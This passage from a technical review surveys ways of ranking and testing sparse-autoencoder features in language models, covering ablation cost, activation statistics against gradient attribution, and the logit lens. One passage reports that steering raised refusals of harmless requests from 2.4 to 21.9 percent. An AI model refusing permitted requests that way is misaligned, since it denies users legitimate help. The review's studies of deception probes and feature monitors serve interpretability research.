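Zero-ablating an inactive feature changes nothing, so a researcher can skip every feature that is inactive on the prompt. In the dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. At that rate, a 100-token prompt would activate at most about 30,000 different features, so testing a dictionary of 2 million features would take at most about 30,000 runs instead of 2 million.

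*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) narrows the pool further, to features active at the few positions that matter for the task, such as the names in a sentence about who gave something to whom. Unlike the first step, this one could miss features that affect the answer, because they may be active only at other positions.

Sparsity saves fewer tests with other interventions, because mean ablation and patching can both change an inactive feature. The ablation that Dupre la Tour and Mossing define doesn't use the encoder and changes the activation along the decoder direction even where the feature is inactive, so nearly all 2 million features would still need testing. Sparsity saves no tests with steering, which is often used to switch on an inactive feature.

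The layers before the edit compute the same values every time, so researchers can also store their output and start each run from there. If the edit is at the middle layer, this halves the computation, so the 30,000 runs take about as much as 15,000 full ones. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which concerns image models, uses the same stored activations at the edited layer for two of its tests.

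Leaving the autoencoder out of steering runs saves a smaller amount of computation. The usual procedure encodes the activation once and decodes twice, first to calculate the reconstruction error and then to produce the edited activation. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) skips all three steps because, once the error is added back, the result is the same as adding a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the activation. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and a dictionary of 131,072 features, each step takes up to about 540 million multiplications per token. Together, the three steps could increase the computation needed to run the model by about a fifth. Ablation still needs one encoding to find how active the features are, but the same encoding works for every feature.

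Batching processes many copies of a prompt at once, each with a different edit. This makes fuller use of the GPU, so the tests finish sooner, but the number of edited runs stays the same.

The choice of metric can affect the amount of computation as much as any of these factors. If the researcher fixes the text of an answer in advance, one forward pass gives the probability of every token in it, whereas generating a 50-token answer takes 50 passes, one after another. But scoring a fixed answer can't show what the edited model would have written instead. Sun distinguishes an edit's effect on each token of a given answer, which can be measured exactly, from its effect on the distribution of all possible answers, which has to be approximated.

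Even with these savings, the model must still run its later layers once per edit. The equivalent of 15,000 full passes per prompt is thousands of times the compute needed for a gradient estimate, and 1,000 prompts would take the equivalent of 15 million passes.

### How long exhaustive tests have taken

Testing every feature is feasible when the dictionary is small and the metric takes little compute. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports zero ablations of every feature in use in nine models, with dictionaries of 2,048 to 16,384 features. The metric was the increase in the model's prediction loss on about 32,768 tokens of Wikipedia text, which required no text generation or grading. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 9,795 features in use, the ablations still required processing about 320 million tokens.

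The same researchers then tried a different intervention, replacing each feature's value with random draws from its other activations, 16 per feature. This time they tested every feature only in the three smallest models. For Llama-3.1-8B they tested 1,418 of the 9,795 features. The selection consisted of the features that other measures had ranked highest, a large group whose decoder directions were unusually close to the direction in which the activations vary most, and 256 chosen at random. They don't explain why they tested only a selection, but it was probably to limit the computation required.

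*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports how long it took to test features in Geneformer, a transformer that processes data on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov ablated all 4,065 features that were active often enough at one layer, on 20 cells each, and measured the effects on features in three later layers. This took 17.7 hours, or about 0.8 seconds per ablation. An earlier study by Kendiukhov took 7.5 hours to trace only 30 features, but it used 200 cells per feature and followed effects through 12 later layers. At that rate, all 4,065 features would have taken about six weeks, so the exhaustive study was practical partly because it measured each feature less thoroughly.

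Researchers test the connections between a language model's components in much the same way as features, and GPT-2 Small has on the order of 10,000 such connections, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026). *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that in the larger GPT-2 Large, a method that patches connections one at a time took about five hours on an A100 GPU to explain the answer to a single query, while two gradient methods took less than 10 seconds. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) similarly reports that gradient estimates for all the components studied in Pythia-410M took 0.8 seconds per prompt.

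### Checking one feature and searching all of them

The time it takes to check a claim about one named feature doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. The 800 completions in Khan and colleagues' design would take about five minutes at the speed used above. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes a dose sweep of about 600 outputs that took half an hour on a laptop. Anyone who publishes a label for a feature therefore has time to test it.

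A single check takes more computation when the right steering strength is unknown. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched for the best layer and strength at which to steer with a given concept. Their directions came from contrasting prompts, not from an autoencoder. They considered it impractical to try every combination even for one concept, because each trial involves generating many responses and having a language model judge them. They allowed 50 trials per search and ran each search three times. For a feature from a dictionary, only the strength has to be found, because the dictionary already fixes the layer.

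To claim that a feature is the most important one for a behaviour, or the only one that contributes, a researcher has to know about all the others. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues had dictionaries of 32,768 features and tested about 500 candidates on 100 X-rays each, which took about 50,000 reports. Testing one whole dictionary would have taken 3.3 million reports, each up to 512 tokens long. Some of the candidates improved the reports, but features the researchers never tested might have improved them more.

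Testing only a shortlist of features can miss some of the most connected ones. The earlier study chose its 30 features from those with the clearest biological labels. In Kendiukhov's exhaustive test, 8 of the 20 features with the most downstream connections had no biological label, so that rule would have excluded them.

Even an exhaustive search of single features leaves out combinations. Kendiukhov's 4,065 features form about 8.3 million pairs, which would take about four years to test at the speed of the exhaustive run. Kendiukhov tested eight of the 11 billion possible triples.

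### Why the cost recurs

A table of measured effects is harder to justify because it can go out of date. The effects depend on the later layers, so further training of the model can change them even if the features stay the same. A new model needs a new table, and usually a new dictionary as well.

Retraining the dictionary also changes the features, even with the same model and data. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compared dictionaries trained from different random starting points. Depending on the model, only 47 to 66 percent of features had a close match in another run. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no close match, so the most valuable results of the search were the least likely to carry over to a new dictionary. This happened because most of the variation in GPT-2's activations lies along a single direction, which each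 autoencoder reconstructs from a different set of features. Removing this direction before training raised the share of the top 50 with a match to 73 percent.

A researcher who has saved all the logits from every ablation can compute a metric for a new behaviour on the same prompts without running the model again. But with 2 million features and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that means storing 100 billion next-token logits for each prompt. Most new behaviours need different prompts, so the researcher would have to repeat the ablations.

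How far results carry over between prompts depends on how similar the prompts are. Sun gave Gemma-2-2B 64 types of addition problem, defined by the number of digits in each of the two numbers. For each type, Sun used gradient estimates to rank the model's roughly 79,000 internal connections by importance. The rankings were related, but the types split into about five groups when Sun linked only those with a rank correlation of at least 0.6. Problems whose first number was longer fell into a different group from problems whose second number was longer. A ranking from one kind of addition problem therefore can't reliably replace new measurements on another, and prompts about unrelated subjects are likely to differ more.

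## Ranking features by when they activate

The proxies that need the least compute use a record of when each feature is active, without intervening on the model. One forward pass over a text and one run of the encoder give the activation of every feature at every token, however large the dictionary. We can't tell from this record what an edit would do, as the example of the two equal coordinates showed, but it might still be a good guide in practice.

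### From activations to a ranking

The simplest scores are a feature's average activation and the share of tokens on which it is active. They show which features activate strongly or often on a set of prompts, but they don't connect any feature to a behaviour.

To make that connection, researchers often compare text that shows a behaviour with text that doesn't. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, looked for features involved in reasoning. They recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage and ranked the features by Cohen's d:

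d_i = (average in reasoning text − average in other text) / s_i

s_i is the standard deviation of feature i's activations, pooled over both sets. Other versions compare the raw averages, or how often the feature is active in each set. The same subtraction works for two models given the same prompts, such as a model before and after further training. OpenAI researchers have compared differences in activation with differences in attribution as ways to choose features.

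If each prompt has an outcome, such as a right or wrong answer, a researcher can correlate the outcome y with the feature's activation a_i:

r_i = cov(a_i, y) / √(var(a_i) · var(y))

In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) compute this from the tokens the model generates, because they want features connected with its output, not its processing of the prompt.

A linear probe that predicts the outcome from one feature is a regression line. Its slope (the probe coefficient) gives the predicted difference in outcome between prompts whose feature scores differ by 1, which is not necessarily the effect of raising the feature by 1. With a probe trained on the whole activation vector, researchers can rank features by w · d_i, which measures how closely the probe's weights w line up with each feature's decoder direction d_i.

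### How well a label predicts activity

Another group of scores measures how well a feature's label predicts when the feature is active. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, compared several of these scores, using 100 passages per feature. They estimated costs assuming that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model does the scoring, except for embedding, which uses a much smaller model.

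| Score | Task, given the label | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict how active the feature is at each token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | Judge whether the marked tokens are the active ones | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | Judge whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | Compare vectors that represent the label and the passage | $50 | 0.32 |

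A high score on any of these measures is still evidence only about when a feature activates. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. Its detection score was 0.6, only slightly better than guessing. They also separately described what features do when steered, and scored each description by how well it matched the steered text. Features with higher fuzzing scores tended to score slightly lower on this measure.

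Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether dictionaries with better labels are also better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders on three models and gave each dictionary an average score for its labels and another for steering, based on whether the steered text was fluent, followed the instruction and expressed the intended concept. The two rankings agreed weakly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.30, which means that the dictionary with the better labels also steered better in about 65 percent of pairs. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest dictionaries (0.54). It fell to about zero when Wang and colleagues steered only with the features that most changed the model's next-token probabilities. The study compared whole dictionaries, so it doesn't show how well a label score ranks the features within one.

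### Features that respond to wording

Ranking features by how differently they activate on two sets of text can select features for the wrong concept. Ma and colleagues compared worked reasoning with general web text in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and took the 100 highest-ranked features from each. These features separated the two kinds of text fairly well, with an average d between about 0.7 and 1.0.

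The researchers then inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into the web text. Between 45 and 90 percent of the features became more active, depending on the combination. Those figures include small increases. In the combinations they report in most detail, 23 to 66 percent of the features showed a large increase (d of at least 0.8). Many of the supposed reasoning features were apparently responding to words common in reasoning, such as "wait" or "let".

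For 248 of the features that passed this test, a language model tried to write ordinary text that activated the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't. It found counterexamples for all 248, and none qualified as a reasoning feature. The standard is strict, since a feature may track reasoning usefully without activating on every paraphrase. The model that wrote the counterexamples also judged whether the features qualified. Still, this is a poor result for a method that many researchers use to find such features.

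Ma and colleagues suggest that sparsity favours cue words. In a simplified autoencoder, the sparsity penalty shrinks each coordinate of the signal by a fixed amount and sets anything smaller to zero. Suppose that amount is 0.3. A cue word that always adds 1 along the same direction leaves an activation of 0.7. If the rest of the reasoning has the same norm but is spread over 100 directions, it adds about 0.1 along each, and the penalty removes nearly all of it. A comparison of activations then mainly finds the cue word.

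They also steered Gemma-3-12B with its three highest-ranked features, adding twice each feature's maximum activation. Accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9 percent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 percent. The features clearly affected the output, but steering that strong may simply have damaged the model.

### Predicted and measured effects

Guo and colleagues tested directly whether activation statistics predict the effects of interventions. They used GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a public autoencoder at one layer. The eleven tasks included naming a country's capital or language, giving antonyms, continuing a pattern and doing arithmetic. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on 1,755 others. The output metric was the log-probability of the right answer, measured in standard deviations for that task. They fitted each probe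 within groups of prompts that had the same task, answer and length, because otherwise it would mostly have detected differences between answers and prompt lengths.

They selected features with FDFI, a statistical method that scores how much each feature helps predict the output while allowing for features that are active together. For each selected feature, they compared the probe coefficient with the attribution, a gradient-based estimate of how much steering would change the output per unit. The median attribution was between 2.8 and 4.6 percent of the coefficient, depending on the model, so treating the coefficient as the effect of steering would typically give a figure more than 20 times too large.

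Some of this gap is noise, because each group contained at most eleven prompts and the coefficients were imprecise. When Guo and colleagues simulated results with the true coefficient equal to the attribution, noise alone lowered the median ratio to between 7 and 23 percent. The observed ratios were lower than in any of the 20,000 simulations for each model, so the gap is real, but the headline figures probably exaggerate it.

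They then steered with the ten features per task that had the largest coefficients, 380 cases in all. For very small steps, the attribution matched the measured effect almost perfectly, while the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times too large. The match is unsurprising because these steps changed the answer's probability by a median of less than 0.1 percent. In a harder test, they steered with the FDFI-selected features by as much as their maximum activation. The attribution had the right sign in 95 to 98 percent of cases and the coefficient in 65 to 83 percent. At five times that strength, the attribution was off by more than half in most cases.

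The gradient and probe predictions differed most clearly in the ablation test. Guo and colleagues set each selected feature to zero on its own and compared the measured effect with both predictions. Gradients predicted the sign of the effect correctly in 91 to 97 percent of cases, and probes in 17 to 35 percent. The average error of the gradient predictions was between 2 and 36 times smaller than that of the probe predictions, depending on the model.

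The probes did worse than guessing because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. They used only the last token of the prompt, so they predicted no effect whenever the feature was active only at earlier tokens. The poor result is therefore partly a fault of this probe design. When the researchers averaged over positions instead, almost none of the predictions were zero, but the sign still disagreed with the attribution in 16 to 54 percent of cases. The attribution was typically 6 to 30 percent of the predicted change.

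### Three sources of the gap

Guo and colleagues prove that the difference between the two predictions splits exactly into three terms:

ρ − α = s + c − e

where ρ is the change that the probe predicts and α is the attribution.

The term s comes from curvature. The probe fits a line across different prompts, whereas the gradient measures the slope at each one. Suppose the answer's log-probability is low on prompts where the feature is weak and high where it is strong, but flat within each group. A line fitted through both groups is steep, but slightly changing the feature's activation on any single prompt barely changes the log-probability.

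The term c comes from everything else that changes along with the feature. In the example of the two equal coordinates, it accounts for the whole gap. In a language model, a feature for Turkey might usually be active alongside features for Istanbul and the Turkish language, so its slope would include the effects of all three. The same problem arises across token positions when the edit changes tokens that the probe doesn't use.

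The term e appears when the size of the edit varies between prompts, as it does in ablation but not in steering, where e is zero. Suppose a feature has activation 10 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the rest, and the slope of the metric with respect to the feature is 0.5 on that prompt and 0 on the rest. The average activation is 1 and the average slope is 0.05, so multiplying them gives an estimated drop of 0.05 in the metric under ablation. The actual average drop is 0.5, ten times as much, because the feature is active exactly where the model is sensitive to it.

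In the steering comparison, s and c were each typically about 40 to 90 percent as large as the coefficient. In the ablations, together they made up 89 to 98 percent of the combined size of the three terms. Most of the probe's error therefore came from curvature and from other activations that varied with the feature.

### Which features a researcher would choose

On the prompt about the language people speak in Turkey, FDFI got the order of features wrong as well as the sizes of their effects. Removing one feature raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.403, but FDFI ranked that feature only 23rd of 39. Removing the top-ranked feature raised the probability to just 0.353, even though that edit was four times as large. A single backward pass predicted both changes closely.

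Guo and colleagues present this as an illustration, which they chose only from cases where attribution had done better than FDFI. Just one combination of model and task qualified. On two other prompts from the same task, about Lebanon and Italy, removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised the right answer's probability by only about one percentage point.

A broader comparison covered 28 combinations of model and task. For each combination, the researchers took the features that FDFI had selected and checked which scores ranked the feature with the largest steering response first. With steering at the maximum activation, attribution ranked that feature first in 16 combinations, FDFI in 3 and the probe coefficient in 1. Choosing at random would pick it in 3.3 combinations on average.

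They also used six rules to choose sets of up to ten features. They removed each set on prompts that the attribution rule hadn't used and measured the size of the average effect. The table gives differences in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability, and a positive number means the attribution set had the larger effect.

| Rule compared with attribution | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Combinations in which attribution did better |
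|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.40 | 0.37 | 2.03 | 0.19 | 28 of 28 |
| Rank test | 0.42 | 0.28 | 2.04 | 0.28 | 28 of 28 |
| Probe coefficient | 0.45 | 0.51 | 2.14 | 0.31 | 28 of 28 |
| Difference in average activation | 0.33 | −0.005 | 1.80 | 0.24 | 24 of 28 |
| FDFI | 0.29 | −0.21 | 1.38 | 0.21 | 23 of 28 |

On Gemma-2-2B, FDFI beat attribution, and the plain difference in average activation tied with attribution. Across all four models, attribution's advantage over FDFI could be due to the choice of tasks, since its 95 percent interval, −0.18 to 1.44, includes zero. The test also suits attribution because it measures ablation effect, and attribution looks for the set with the largest predicted ablation effect. Even so, the choice of activation statistic evidently matters a great deal, since the sets chosen by probe coefficient had almost no effect, at most 0.03 standard deviations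 on average in any model.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found something similar with a probe for truth. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, then ranked features in two ways, by their alignment with the probe's weights and by the gradient of the model's answer. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared in both rankings, although chance would have produced fewer than one. Removing 54 features that ranked high in both flipped 27 percent of the answers. Removing 54 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. The difference was smaller when the researchers ranked features on half the data and tested them on the other half. Removing the shared features then flipped 12 percent of the answers, and removing the probe-only features flipped 8.5 percent.

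Alignment with the probe doesn't measure how active a feature is. When Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 features by both alignment and activation, ablating them flipped 17.6 percent of answers, compared with 6.1 percent for the 16 best-aligned features. Activation alone isn't enough either, because an ablation's effect also depends on how sensitive the answer is to the feature, and that sensitivity had almost no correlation (0.07) with the feature's average activation.

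### Steering with the top-ranked features

Steering methods often add many features together, so a ranking can be useful even if it misplaces some of them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) tests four ways of choosing the top k features: by difference in average activation, by difference in how often they activate, by both together, and by mutual information, which measures any statistical dependence, linear or not. The tasks were to follow the prompt when it contradicts what the model has learned, to write positively, and to avoid toxic language.

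As k rose from 100 to 1,500, success usually increased at first and then levelled off or fell. The researchers also kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with random picks from ranks 51 to 150. Some of the 32 random versions beat the original top 100. A few would probably do so by chance in that many attempts, but the result suggests that small differences in rank mean little.

One reason is that an autoencoder may split a concept among several features with similar directions, and some of these can rank low. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced part of each selection with close neighbours of the top features. These are the success rates on Gemma-2-2B, in percent, with ranges that cover the four rules:

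| Method | Following the prompt | Positive writing | Avoiding toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 41.1 | 38.5 | 62.5 |
| Difference in raw activations, no autoencoder | 60.3 | 42.5 | 70.8 |
| Top k features | 58.5–59.8 | 44.4–50.0 | 71.3–73.8 |
| Top features and their neighbours | 59.5–60.1 | 46.4–50.5 | 73.3–75.5 |

Steering with the top features worked far better than no steering, and adding neighbours mostly gained a point or two. The largest gain in the main comparison was on Llama-2-7B, where the rate of non-toxic text rose from 80.8 to 85.3 percent. That figure needs some caution because, with larger values of k, the same selection rule made the model produce meaningless text, which also counts as non-toxic.

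### Correlation followed by a test

CorrSteer makes a better case for activation statistics, because it uses them only to find candidates. In each layer, Cho and colleagues select the feature whose activation correlates most with success. They then steer the model with all of these features, setting each one's strength to its average activation on successful answers, and measure whether its performance improves.

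On Gemma-2 2B, this raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 52.2 to 55.5 percent. Refusals of harmful requests in the HarmBench test rose from 46.6 to 73.8 percent, though with only 108 examples the results varied widely between runs. The procedure took about nine minutes on one GPU for 4,000 examples and needed no backward passes. A selection rule based on Fisher information, which needs backward passes, reached only 52.8 percent on MMLU.

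Steering lowered average accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 54.4 to 40.3 percent, again with large variation. In a separate test of steering strength, the normal setting raised refusals of harmless requests from 2.4 to 21.9 percent. Much of the MMLU gain may come from formatting. In one run, steering reached 56.3 percent, but the unsteered model reached 55.4 percent when forced to answer A, B, C or D. Cho and colleagues reply that steering still reached 55.1 percent after they removed the features for punctuation, code and other formatting. But a feature labelled as medical could still affect the format of an answer.

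Steering with random features, as a control, reduced accuracy on MMLU to about 6 percent. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so the random features presumably stopped the model from giving usable answers. This shows that the choice of features matters, but the control is easy to beat.

A variant of the method gives a more useful measure of the candidates' quality because it tests each feature and keeps only those that improve on the unsteered model. In Llama-3.1 8B, with one candidate from each of 31 layers, it kept 27 for HarmBench and 24 for MMLU, but only 5 for a harder version of MMLU. Correlation therefore found features with the desired effect between 16 and 87 percent of the time, depending on the task, which is good enough for a shortlist if the features are then tested.

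### Uses that need no causal role

Activation statistics are well suited to detection. A monitor that raises an alarm when a feature is active only needs the feature's activity to match the concept, whether or not later layers use the feature. Tiwari and colleagues found that removing the features specific to their probe shifted the probe's output about five times as much as removing the shared features, but changed far fewer of the model's answers. The probe-specific features may therefore be good indicators even though they are poor targets for intervention.

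The same goes for describing a body of text, or finding passages on a subject. The risk in all these uses is the one Ma and colleagues exposed. A feature that responds to the word "wait" would be a bad detector of reasoning, even if it separated the original two sets well. Researchers can check for this without intervening on the model, by running it on new text that contains the cue words without the concept, or the reverse.

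## Predicting a feature's effect from its weights or a single forward pass

A record of activations shows when a feature is active. An active feature adds its decoder direction to the residual stream, and that direction stays fixed once training ends. Researchers can therefore study a feature's output without running any text, by working out how its decoder direction would affect the rest of the model.

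### The logit lens

The last step of a language model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. In 2020 a blogger writing as nostalgebraist proposed, in *interpreting GPT*, applying this step early, to the residual stream at a middle layer, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. This is the logit lens, and researchers now use it on single features too. With U for the unembedding matrix, N for the normalization that the model applies just before it, and d_i for the feature's decoder direction, the calculation is

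ℓ_i = U N(d_i)

Each entry of ℓ_i is one token's score, and the feature most directly promotes the tokens with the highest scores. For the "hair" feature described earlier, the top five are all forms of "hair". Stronger activation scales every score by the same factor, so the order of the tokens doesn't depend on the prompt. The sizes of the scores are less reliable, because the normalization when the model runs depends on everything else in the residual stream.

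The logit lens leaves out whatever later layers do with the feature. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, show exactly which part of the effect it keeps. Suppose n attention and MLP blocks come after the feature, and let J_k describe how the output of block k responds to a small change in its input. Leaving normalization aside, raising the feature's activation by one unit changes the logits by about

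U (I + J_n) ⋯ (I + J_2)(I + J_1) d_i

where I, the identity matrix, stands for the part of the signal that passes a block unchanged. With two blocks, this multiplies out to

U d_i + U J_1 d_i + U J_2 d_i + U J_2 J_1 d_i

The first term is the logit lens. In each of the others, at least one later block reads the feature and writes something new. The number of terms doubles with each block, so a feature with 20 layers (40 blocks) after it has about a trillion terms, and the logit lens keeps only one. Most of the others may be tiny, but their sum need not be. A feature in the last layer has no blocks after it, so the logit lens captures its whole effect apart from normalization.

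The J matrices depend on the prompt, so including them requires running the model. Lee and colleagues include them and find coherent sets of tokens for some features whose logit-lens tokens make no sense.

### Early and late layers

Studies of different layers fit this account. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that features in shallow layers promote generic tokens or tokens from a mixture of languages, while those in deeper layers promote coherent vocabulary from one language.

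Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, used ablation to measure how a feature's effect changes with depth. They selected features whose decoder direction points clearly toward the embedding of one token, set each feature to zero where it was active, and recorded the change in that token's logit. In one set of autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, the logit fell by an average of 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. Early ablations disrupted later layers about seven times as much as late ones, probably in part because early layers have more layers after them.

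A feature that clearly matches a token doesn't necessarily have a large effect. Across six models, ablating features for ordinary nouns lowered the noun's logit by an average of 0.063, and only 13 percent of these features changed it by more than 0.1, compared with 58 percent of features tied to numbers.

In early layers, the logit lens may show what activated a feature rather than what the feature promotes. GPT-2 and Gemma 2 use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn final vectors into logits. A feature that represents the current token and writes a vector close to that token's embedding will therefore appear to promote the same token. Cho and colleagues found that the top logit-lens token matched the top activating token for 89 percent of single-token features, compared with 12 percent of other features. In GPT-2, 91 percent of the single-token features were in the first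 layer. The token after "primary" is seldom another "primary", so such a match is weak evidence of the feature's effect on the output.

### Labels based on the output

If the logit lens describes a feature's effect, labels based on it should predict steered text better than labels based on activating text. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues tested this in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) with two kinds of output-based label. For the first, they gave a language model the 50 tokens with the highest logit-lens scores and the 50 with the lowest, and asked it to describe the feature. For the second, they amplified the feature on 32 short random prompts and used the tokens whose logits changed most on average. The second method is an intervention and includes effects that pass through later layers, but it needs new runs for each feature.

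They scored the labels in two ways. In the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, a judge saw three sets of text, one steered with the feature and two steered with different random features, and had to pick the set that matched the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

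These are the percentages of labels that passed, for sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream or on MLP layers:

| Basis of the label | GPT-2 residual, input | GPT-2 residual, output | GPT-2 MLP, input | GPT-2 MLP, output | Llama-3.1-8B MLP, input | Llama-3.1-8B MLP, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 44.4 | 44.1 | 39.7 | 34.0 | 56.4 | 49.6 |
| Logit lens | 23.7 | 42.8 | 6.3 | 38.3 | 20.2 | 48.2 |
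| Amplification | 25.4 | 43.4 | 6.1 | 36.5 | 25.4 | 53.1 |
| Activating text and logit lens | 59.6 | 47.2 | 51.2 | 38.1 | 62.1 | 45.8 |

Activating text was far better for predicting what activates a feature. On the output test, the first three rows differ by at most about five points, and their order varies. The case for output-based labels is stronger for Gemma 2's residual stream, where labels from the logit lens passed the output test for 56.5 percent of features, those from amplification for 54.9 percent and those from activating text for 49.2 percent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues recommend combining the sources, which clearly improved results on the input test in all three sets above. No method did well on the output test, and for GPT-2's MLP features, labels from activating text were hardly better than guessing.

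A feature's input and output labels can also complement each other. One feature was active on text about business and competition, while its output label concerned war. Together, the labels suggest a feature for expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither label conveys alone. When the researchers compared the labels for 100 features by hand, 41 percent of the pairs were similar and 13 percent had no clear relation. In the rest, one label generalized the other or added to it.

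Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that applying the logit lens to all the MLP neurons in Gemma 2 2B takes about 140 times less computation than searching 25,000 passages for text that activates them. The logit lens also works for features that no passage in the search activates. The researchers took 1,850 such features and built prompts from their output-based labels and tokens. These prompts activated 62 percent of the residual-stream features and 9 percent of the MLP features. The test was lenient, since it allowed up to 1,600 prompts per feature and counted any activation as a success.

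Both output-based methods will still give a poor label to a feature whose role can't be expressed in tokens, such as one that tracks position in the text.

### Four projections of one feature

The weights also show part of what the logit lens omits. Liu and Deng project each feature onto four parts of the model, two of which belong to the attention step in the next layer. In an attention step, several heads work in parallel, each computing a query and a key vector at every position. Within each head, a position attends most to earlier positions whose keys match its query.

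| Weights multiplied | What the result predicts |
|---|---|
| The feature's encoder vector and the token embeddings | Which input tokens activate the feature |
| Its decoder direction and the unembedding matrix (the logit lens) | Which output tokens the feature promotes |
| Its decoder direction and a head's query matrix | What a position looks for when the feature is active there |
| Its decoder direction and a head's key matrix | How much attention later positions pay to that position |

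Liu and Deng looked for features with a clear role in predicting tokens. They required a feature's top ten tokens to have similar spellings and embeddings, and its scores to be concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of Gemma 2's features met these criteria on the output side, but the share ranged from 10 to 50 percent across the cut-offs they tried.

The pattern across layers was more stable. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate matrices for reading and predicting tokens, almost no early features passed the output-side test, but more than half did in the last layer. The share of features passing the input-side test was high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model. In Gemma 2, which uses one matrix for both, both projections were high at both ends of the model and lower in the middle. This supports the suspicion that early matches in Gemma 2 partly reflect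 the input.

Liu and Deng then tested the predictions by ablation at eight layers each of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the model on the text that activated each selected feature most, set the feature to zero, and measured the change in the logit of its top token. For comparison, they ablated a feature that failed all three criteria but was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar length. Depending on the layer, the selected feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100 percent of pairs. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for selected features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the others.

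This is good evidence that the logit lens identifies a token the feature affects, at least among features with coherent tokens. It is weaker evidence about which features matter most. The comparison feature had no predicted connection to that token, so its effect on the token should be small. The selected features also changed the whole output distribution far more. But each selected feature was at its peak activation, while its partner only had to be active, so the edits may have differed greatly in size.

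For attention, Liu and Deng simulated how a head would distribute its attention across every feature in the dictionary. They called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, ten features received more than 95 percent of its attention. They called a feature a key hub if the ten features that attended to it most gave it, on average, more than a quarter of their attention. Ablating a query specialist changed the predicted head's attention more than ablating a matched feature did in 93 to 100 percent of pairs. For key hubs, the range was 88 to 98 percent, but the absolute changes were small, typically around a thousandth of a later position's attention. These tests measured only attention, so a feature could pass them without affecting the model's output.

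In Gemma 2, features with coherent output tokens tended to have weaker attention scores than other features. Ranking features only by how clear their logit-lens tokens are is therefore likely to miss some that direct attention. The attention projections cover only the next layer, so they miss a feature's effect on heads in later layers. Ablation can't test the encoder projection, because that projection predicts what activates a feature rather than what the feature does.

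All four projections are also the same for every prompt, so they can't show that a feature matters for one question and not for another.

### The output score

Arad and colleagues add a single forward pass to the logit lens to test whether a feature can really make the model produce its tokens. They first take the feature's top 20 logit-lens tokens. They then run the model on the neutral phrase "In my experience," and, at the feature's layer, raise its activation by ten times the activation of whichever feature is most active there. After the remaining layers have run, they find which of the 20 tokens now ranks highest among the model's predictions and calculate

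P = (1 − r/|V|) p

where r is that token's rank, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the feature raised minus P without it. Since the phrase gives the 20 tokens almost no probability to begin with, the second term is close to zero and the unedited run can be skipped.

The rank has little effect on the score. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even at rank 1,000 the factor in brackets is 0.996, and the score is nearly the same as the probability of the best token. The "hair" feature scored 0.81, and the "primary" feature, which steered badly, scored 0.000005.

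The researchers also define an input score, which needs no intervention. They collect 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature, take the most activating token from each, and calculate the share of these tokens that appear among the 20 logit-lens tokens. The "primary" feature scores 0.82 and the "hair" feature scores zero.

Among 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, high input and output scores rarely occurred together. Features in the first half of each model mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, and features in the last third showed the reverse. Both scores were low in the layers between. The few features that scored high on both often worked poorly for steering. One had "contact" as its top token, but steering with it made the model repeat "lenses", as if "contact" had just appeared.

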